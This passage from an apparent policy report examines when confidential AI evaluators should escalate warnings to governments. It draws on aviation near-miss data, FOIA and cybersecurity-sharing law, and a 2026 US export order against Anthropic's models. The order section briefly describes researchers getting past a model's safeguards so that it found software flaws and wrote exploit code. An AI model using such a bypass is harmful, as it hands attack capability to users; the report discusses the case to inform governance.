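| Airline pilots' safety reports | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | PSA saw its own pilots' reports; the FAA's air traffic arm had limited access |
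| Cockpit collision-avoidance instructions | About 15 a month, April 2023 to March 2025 | PSA reviewed those on its own aircraft, often months later; the air traffic arm had limited access; helicopter operators were largely unaware of them |
| ARIA, an automated FAA risk monitor | 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | The FAA, but not PSA |
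| PDARS, FAA records based on radar | 348 encounters within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA, but not PSA |
| Army hazard and near-miss reports | No near midair collisions | The Army |

NASA's confidential system and the controllers' own reporting programme also contained reports of close calls, and the FAA's air traffic arm could see both. According to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), radar data showed a further danger, since 49% of helicopters on the route had exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

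The authority that could move the route therefore already had most of the evidence, but it had not used the radar records to track close encounters. ARIA produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. Homendy describes these reviews as subjective and focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule. Reviewers did not normally check for voluntary reports about the same events.

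After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers at the tower also suggested moving or removing that section of the route. The FAA did not adopt the idea. It also refused to mark collision hotspots on the helicopter chart, saying that hotspots concern movements on the ground. The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the FAA's failure to review available data and act on recommendations (quoted in AIN, 2026).

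Confidentiality was not the main obstacle here, because the Army took no part in the FAA's data-sharing programme and didn't ask the agency for data. Controllers filed 520 confidential reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023 and said they felt comfortable doing so, although some other FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. Despite the controllers' reports, the route stayed where it was.

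This weakens the argument for near-absolute confidentiality, in which every lost report counts as a lost chance to prevent harm. But it also weakens the case for escalation, because a warning to the FAA would have repeated what was already in the agency's own records. The third row of the earlier table covers a government that ignores most warnings. In that case, an escalation rule does more harm than good if reporting falls by more than 25%.

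Wei and Heim point out that regulators sometimes avoid collecting reports that might make them look bad. The FAA may have had a similar reason to overlook these reports, since it had approved the helicopter route. An AI agency that had publicly declared a model safe would be in the same position, which is another reason to name a second recipient in the evaluator's contract.

The collision also shows the value of warning people who can then protect themselves. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had triggered collision-avoidance instructions in airliners. The NTSB wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in such an event while the data are still available.

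### What may limit the chilling effect

Announcing the exceptions to confidentiality in advance should reassure sources who have nothing to report that falls under them, but it also shows other sources what to hide. Edwards expects therapists to explain the duty to warn before treatment starts, which lets patients monitor what they say. Advance notice may therefore do more to keep sources reporting ordinary problems than grave ones. An embedded evaluator can partly overcome this because it can find a suspicious login in the records even if no manager mentions it.

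Limiting the custodian's discretion should help for a similar reason. A developer that knows an evaluator will report only copied weights or an escaped agent need not worry that a tense meeting will lead to a call to the government. The evidence from therapy is less encouraging, because Edwards found more homicides under mandatory duties even though Arizona and other states had demanding tests. Arizona's duty applied only when a patient explicitly threatened an identifiable victim with imminent serious harm or death, and appeared to have the intent and ability to carry out the threat. Patients may not have known or trusted these limits, so a narrow rule helps only if sources understand it.

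Restrictions on how the government may use a report reduce what the source has to lose. The FAA, for example, cannot use an ordinary NASA report to punish a pilot. But an AI developer risks more than a fine, because a warning may delay a release worth billions of dollars. No sensible restriction could prevent such a delay, since the warning may be meant to stop a dangerous release.

A separate legal duty on the source to report probably does the most to protect the custodian. If the law already requires a developer to report an escaped agent within a day, as nuclear operators must report many faults, an evaluator's promise to report it matters only to a developer that intends to break the law. The developer gains little by hiding the escape from the evaluator, because it must tell the government anyway. A duty that developers can avoid by not testing would be much less useful.

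### From pilots and patients to AI developers

AI developers may react to escalation rules more strongly than pilots do, and more deliberately than patients do, because they are companies rather than individuals deciding separately whether to speak. Their lawyers will read an escalation clause closely and advise on how to avoid triggering it. A developer can restrict access to certain logs, send sensitive questions through its legal department or choose a less demanding evaluator.

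The harm from silence also differs between therapy and AI evaluation. A duty to warn could increase killings if it leads patients to avoid treatment that might have prevented violence. A developer that excludes an evaluator loses a second opinion, but its own safety staff may still fix the problem. The comparison with therapy is closest when the evaluator would find faults that the company would miss.

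The developer's employees have more in common with pilots. An engineer may be willing to tell an evaluator that a safeguard keeps failing, as long as her manager never learns who said so. If a rule reassured the company's lawyers but exposed its engineers' identities, evaluators would lose some of their most useful information.

One advantage of having so few developers is that an evaluator will notice if a developer that used to grant 20 staff interviews now grants three, whereas NASA cannot notice that a particular pilot has stopped reporting. An assessment agreement could require evaluators to record refused interviews and documents before and after an escalation clause takes effect. Evaluators could then spot a change early enough to ask why it happened, though data from so few companies would not prove the cause.

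The disadvantage is that a single departure matters. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum's exchange contributed equally and one left because of an escalation rule, the exchange would lose about 17% of its submissions. That is far below the 62.5% limit for grave matters alone, but almost equal to the 18% limit in the example where ordinary lessons are very valuable. The loss would be worse if the company that left had the most to hide.

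## What governments may do with the information

A developer deciding how much to show an evaluator has to guess what a government would do with a warning. American law protects confidential business information fairly well from publication, but does much less to limit how an agency acts on it. Developers who fear an excessive response can point to June 2026, when a report about a weakness in one AI model led the US government to issue an order that took two models offline worldwide.

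### Whether the public can obtain a warning

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone else. Congress did not define "confidential", but in 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that business information was confidential if its release would probably make such information harder for the government to obtain in future, or would cause substantial competitive harm to the firm that supplied it.

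The next important ruling, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), concerned INPO's reports on events at nuclear plants. INPO gave the reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency would not release them without INPO's consent, and a campaign group requested them under FOIA. The full appeals court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It kept the 1974 test for information that a firm has to supply, but held that information a firm volunteers is confidential if the firm would not customarily release it to the public.

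The judges reasoned that the two kinds of source can react differently to publication. A firm that is required to report must keep doing so, though it may report less reliably, while a volunteer can stop. The campaigners objected that an agency and an industry could agree to keep a submission voluntary in order to hide it, even if the agency had the power to demand it. The majority replied that FOIA doesn't oblige agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. That may be right as law, but it doesn't answer the campaigners' worry. A government that relied on evaluators' voluntary warnings, when it could have required reports from developers, would be choosing the more secret arrangement.

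The Supreme Court narrowed the difference in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. The court rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether information loses its protection without such an assurance.

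Anyone who reports voluntarily can ask for a promise of privacy before sending anything, but a developer with a legal duty to report has to accept whatever the law says about publication. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, the public can read operators' written accounts of reportable events.

An evaluator's warning to a federal agency counts as voluntary under FOIA if the evaluator's contract requires it but no law does. The evaluator should mark the warning as confidential and get the agency's written assurance of privacy, before sending the details if time allows. Agencies must normally notify a business before releasing confidential information it submitted. The agency might send that notice to the evaluator, so the contract should require the evaluator to pass it on to the developer.

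Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act limits the release of a report to the public, but it doesn't stop one agency from passing the report to another or a prosecutor from using it.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further for one type of information. It lets private bodies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the federal government. These include details of a security flaw or of a method for defeating a security control. The sender must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. In return, nobody can sue the sender for sharing in the way the Act prescribes, the sharing does not break antitrust law, and agencies may not release the information under FOIA.

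The Act also bars agencies from using an indicator to regulate the sender's lawful activities, including through enforcement action, though they may use it to inform new rules on protecting computer systems. They may also use it to prevent death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to prosecute certain crimes, such as espionage and the theft of trade secrets. A developer therefore has much more protection than Exemption 4 offers, but not complete immunity.

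Technical details of how a thief copied a model's weights would probably qualify as an indicator. A finding that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen would not, because it does not describe a threat to a computer system. O'Brien and colleagues warned that companies may report too little if they fear that some reports fall outside the legal protections, and this limit gives them reason for that fear. Under the Act, receiving an indicator also creates no duty to warn anybody or to act, so a sender cannot count on a response.

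These protections are temporary as well. The Act lapsed on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it that November and, in early 2026, extended it to 30 September 2026. An evaluator sharing information in December 2026 has these protections only if Congress has renewed the Act again, so its contract should not depend on the Act alone.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

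Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. Amazon did not confirm this, and a spokesperson said that governments often ask for the company's views on security risks and that it does not share details of those conversations, according to Insider.gr's *Amazon*.

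At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

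Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness this narrow, no frontier developer could release anything new. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

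Officials gave a different account. According to Insider.gr, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that they had acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. S&P Global (2026) also reported him saying that no other departments had conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

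On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, around 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, though S&P Global calls this a partial reversal. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

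### Whether fear of an excessive response is reasonable

On the public evidence, the order went well beyond what the finding justified. Anthropic tested other models, including much weaker ones, and found that all of them could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in the Amazon report as already available in existing models. The order also puzzled some experts who favour export controls on advanced AI. One of them, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, pointed out that it even stopped Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research.

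The best defence of the government is that it could not safely wait. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two grounds for controlling a model. A government can control a model only if it gives an adversary something unavailable elsewhere, which is the test Anthropic wanted, or it can control any model with a sensitive capability, since nobody can recall a capability that has spread. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this concern with it. If the report is accurate, a ban on foreign users makes more sense, but that would not explain why officials could not give the company their reasons in private.

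The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the rules cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreign nationals generally. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology, and Fable's users never see its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that users can train an imitation model on the answers, but under the regulations, merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

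A court might suspend such an order during an emergency, when the country needs it most. The order affected American users, but only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If the company had been able to check, a criminal with an American passport could have kept using the model. Export rules also exempt software already widely available, so such an order would probably achieve little once a developer had published a model's weights.

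An agreement that limits how an agency uses a confidential custodian's warning has to cover protective measures as well as penalties. A rule like the one that stops the FAA from using NASA's reports for penalties would not have prevented the order in this episode, because nobody fined Anthropic and the government presented the order as protection rather than punishment. The agreement can't sensibly forbid protective measures, but it could require the agency to give the company written reasons, choose the narrowest measure that works, and let any order expire within days unless a technical review supports it.

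Without limits on what governments may do with the information, evaluators would have to be more certain of a risk before reporting it. Reporting a modest chance of catastrophe is much harder to justify if the government might respond the same day by withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

This single order, which lasted 18 days, shows that a government can respond excessively, and developers would be imprudent to ignore that. It does not show how often a well-documented warning would lead to such a response. As far as public accounts show, Amazon was also not acting as a custodian, since it had tested the model itself and made no known promise to keep the result secret. A government might react more calmly to an evaluator whose contract named the agency, the evidence required and the permitted response.

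The order did not stop information from reaching the government, at least formally. Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for testing and send officials its threat reports before publishing them. The June executive order includes a voluntary process for companies to show models to the government before release. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow that process. Companies that share information under such a threat may tell officials little beyond what they ask for.

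Hoefer says a published standard is still needed to set out which findings lead to which restrictions. Anthropic has proposed part of one, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google as drafting partners. The proposal would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easy the technique is to find. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first two. Developers should not write the standard alone, because they benefit from low scores, but an agency could adopt the criteria and attach a response to each level. A low score might lead to a request for a fix within two weeks, and only the highest score to an immediate suspension.

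### A fusion centre for AI threats

A month after the order, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed a standing body, called an AI Threat Fusion Center, to replace this kind of improvisation. Hersman is a researcher at GovAI who once ran the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. Companies would tell the center about suspicious users, dangerous prompts and outputs, and what their models can do. Intelligence agencies would tell it what hostile groups are trying to build. Staff with security clearances would combine this information, test models in secret and send warnings in a crisis. Hersman would begin with biological threats, since channels for sharing information about cyber threats already exist.

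The proposal addresses a legal problem that most discussions of escalation miss. A developer that finds its model can help design a weapon may break export-control law by sending the details to someone not authorised to have them. The penalties can be criminal, so keeping quiet is safer for the developer. A body with a clear mandate could settle in advance who may receive such a finding.

Hersman also proposes firewalls to stop officials from using shared threat data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. Companies would not hand over identifiable user logs or proprietary information, and those acting in good faith would have some protection from liability. The centre would stay out of foreign intelligence collection and domestic policing, and companies would help govern it.

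As explained above, a firewall against punishment would not have stopped the June order. Hersman's passing suggestion of export-control safe harbours as an incentive to join is more useful here, because it would limit the power that Commerce actually used. The proposal does not cover cases where a company reports a danger that requires the government to restrict its model. Total immunity would go too far, and the most a government can offer may be a promise of written reasons and quick review.

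Company seats on the governing body have advantages and risks similar to those at INPO. They should make firms more willing to share information, but they could also let firms soften a warning about one of their own models. The proposal mainly concerns companies and agencies, so an evaluator with a finding that the developer wanted to keep quiet would need its own right to submit it.

### What a state could do with a dangerous capability

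The reasons to escalate a risk to a government are that it can use legal powers no developer has, prepare people who will never see an evaluator's report, such as hospital managers and power grid operators, and act quickly. The June order, for example, came three days after the models' release.

Officials who read the same report also learn that a powerful tool exists, and they may want it for themselves. The US National Security Agency knew for years of a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it to spy without telling Microsoft. The agency's attack code leaked, and in May 2017 hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. An agency that learned of a model's unusual skill at hacking could likewise ask for private access to the model and leave the public's computers unprotected.

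A government could use its knowledge to favour a company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Officials may instead have acted on information about Anthropic's Fable model that they did not have about its rivals. Because the order was secret and gave few reasons, Anthropic could not rule out favouritism and the government could not easily disprove it. OpenAI had a related complaint. It limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

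Officials may also suppress a finding that embarrasses them. An agency that had approved a model for military use, for example, could classify evidence that the model was unsafe. It would then be a crime for many of the people who knew about the evidence to tell the public.

### Recipients, records, notice and publication

Four safeguards could make such misuse harder, and each has a typical way of failing.

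| Safeguard | Misuse it makes harder | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| More than one recipient | One agency buries or exploits the finding | The recipients answer to the same person, or one of them leaks |
| A record of each transfer | Officials deny having received it, or pass it on quietly | Nobody outside the agency checks the record |
| Notice to legislators or a judge | An agency acts, or fails to act, with no outside review | The reviewers lack technical advice and defer to the agency |
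| Later publication | Secrecy outlasts the danger | The agency keeps extending the delay |

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) studied when the British and American AI safety institutes should pass information to their counterparts abroad. She warns that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and that companies may withhold information from an institute that shares it too widely. She would not share test results by default before a model's release, but allows that trusted allies might receive sensitive material bilaterally.

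If recipients act independently, adding a second is worth much more than adding a third. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each has a 10% chance of burying a warning and a 2% chance of leaking it. With one recipient, the chance that nobody acts is 10%. With two, it falls to 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%, while the chance of a leak rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. A third would reduce the chance that nobody acts by less than one percentage point and raise the chance of a leak by almost two. The calculation doesn't hold for recipients who influence each other or answer to the same person, since two offices under the same minister may well bury the same report.

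Different recipients need different details. To improve their screening, health authorities may need to know which family of pathogens a model can help with, but not the prompts that produce the instructions. An oversight body may need to know only that the warning exists, who received it and when they must reply.

Knowing that a warning exists, even without its contents, can be enough for a government body to obtain it. In August 2019 an American intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The intelligence agencies' inspector general judged it credible and urgent, and the law gave the director of national intelligence seven days to send it to Congress. The director held it back on legal advice from the Justice Department. In September the inspector general told the congressional committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents,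 and they obtained it within weeks. An evaluator's contract could similarly provide that when one recipient gets a warning, another is told on the first day that it exists.

Judges can review urgent measures without slowing them down. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general may authorise emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent at once, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would have let Commerce suspend Fable on 12 June and required it to justify the order to a judge by 19 June. In fact, no judge had to approve the order, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual law on challenging federal agencies. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order, but not until 23 June.

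Governments must wait to publish details of a risk until doing so no longer helps attackers, and they should never publish some details of biological weapons. An agency can still disclose that it received a warning, what it did and how long it took. From 2027 California must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents reported to it. Even if readers can guess which companies were involved, they will see whether the state is receiving reports. In the case of the June order, outside lawyers could check which rules the government had relied on only after Bloomberg published the Commerce letter on 16 June.

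### When the authority is the suspected danger

An evaluator may discover that a security agency has asked a developer for a version of its model that helps officials track political opponents. If the evaluator's contract names that agency as the recipient of its reports, reporting to it would warn the people responsible and might lead them to classify the evidence, so the evaluator should report to the second recipient instead. If the developer's leaders are not involved, the evaluator should also tell them, because the company can refuse the request or challenge it in court.

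The choice of second recipient matters most here. The president can dismiss an inspector general, who works inside the executive branch. Members of Congress from both parties are harder to remove or silence, though they have less technical help and some may leak the information. If the evidence is classified, an evaluator should get legal advice before an emergency about which officials it may lawfully tell, since telling the wrong one could be a crime.

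A foreign government is usually a poor substitute. It may have its own use for the capability, and export-control or secrecy laws may forbid sharing the information with it. The exception is when the danger is specific to that country and its own officials are the ones who can respond, as with an AI agent inside its computer systems. If every lawful recipient appears to be involved in the abuse, the evaluator may have to publish, but only facts that prove it without showing anyone how to use the model.

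If the only concern about telling an agency of a real danger is that it might exploit the finding, the evaluator can first tell those who can remove the danger. For example, if a model has discovered a flaw in widely used software, the software's maker can fix it. Once most users have installed the fix, a spy agency gains little from learning about the flaw. This works less well for biological dangers, where no company can issue a fix.

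These exceptions need specific evidence, such as a written request from the agency or a record that it ignored an earlier warning. Any government might misuse a dangerous capability, so an evaluator that withheld reports whenever misuse was possible would never report anything. It would then be deciding on its own which dangers the public should face, without answering to voters or courts.
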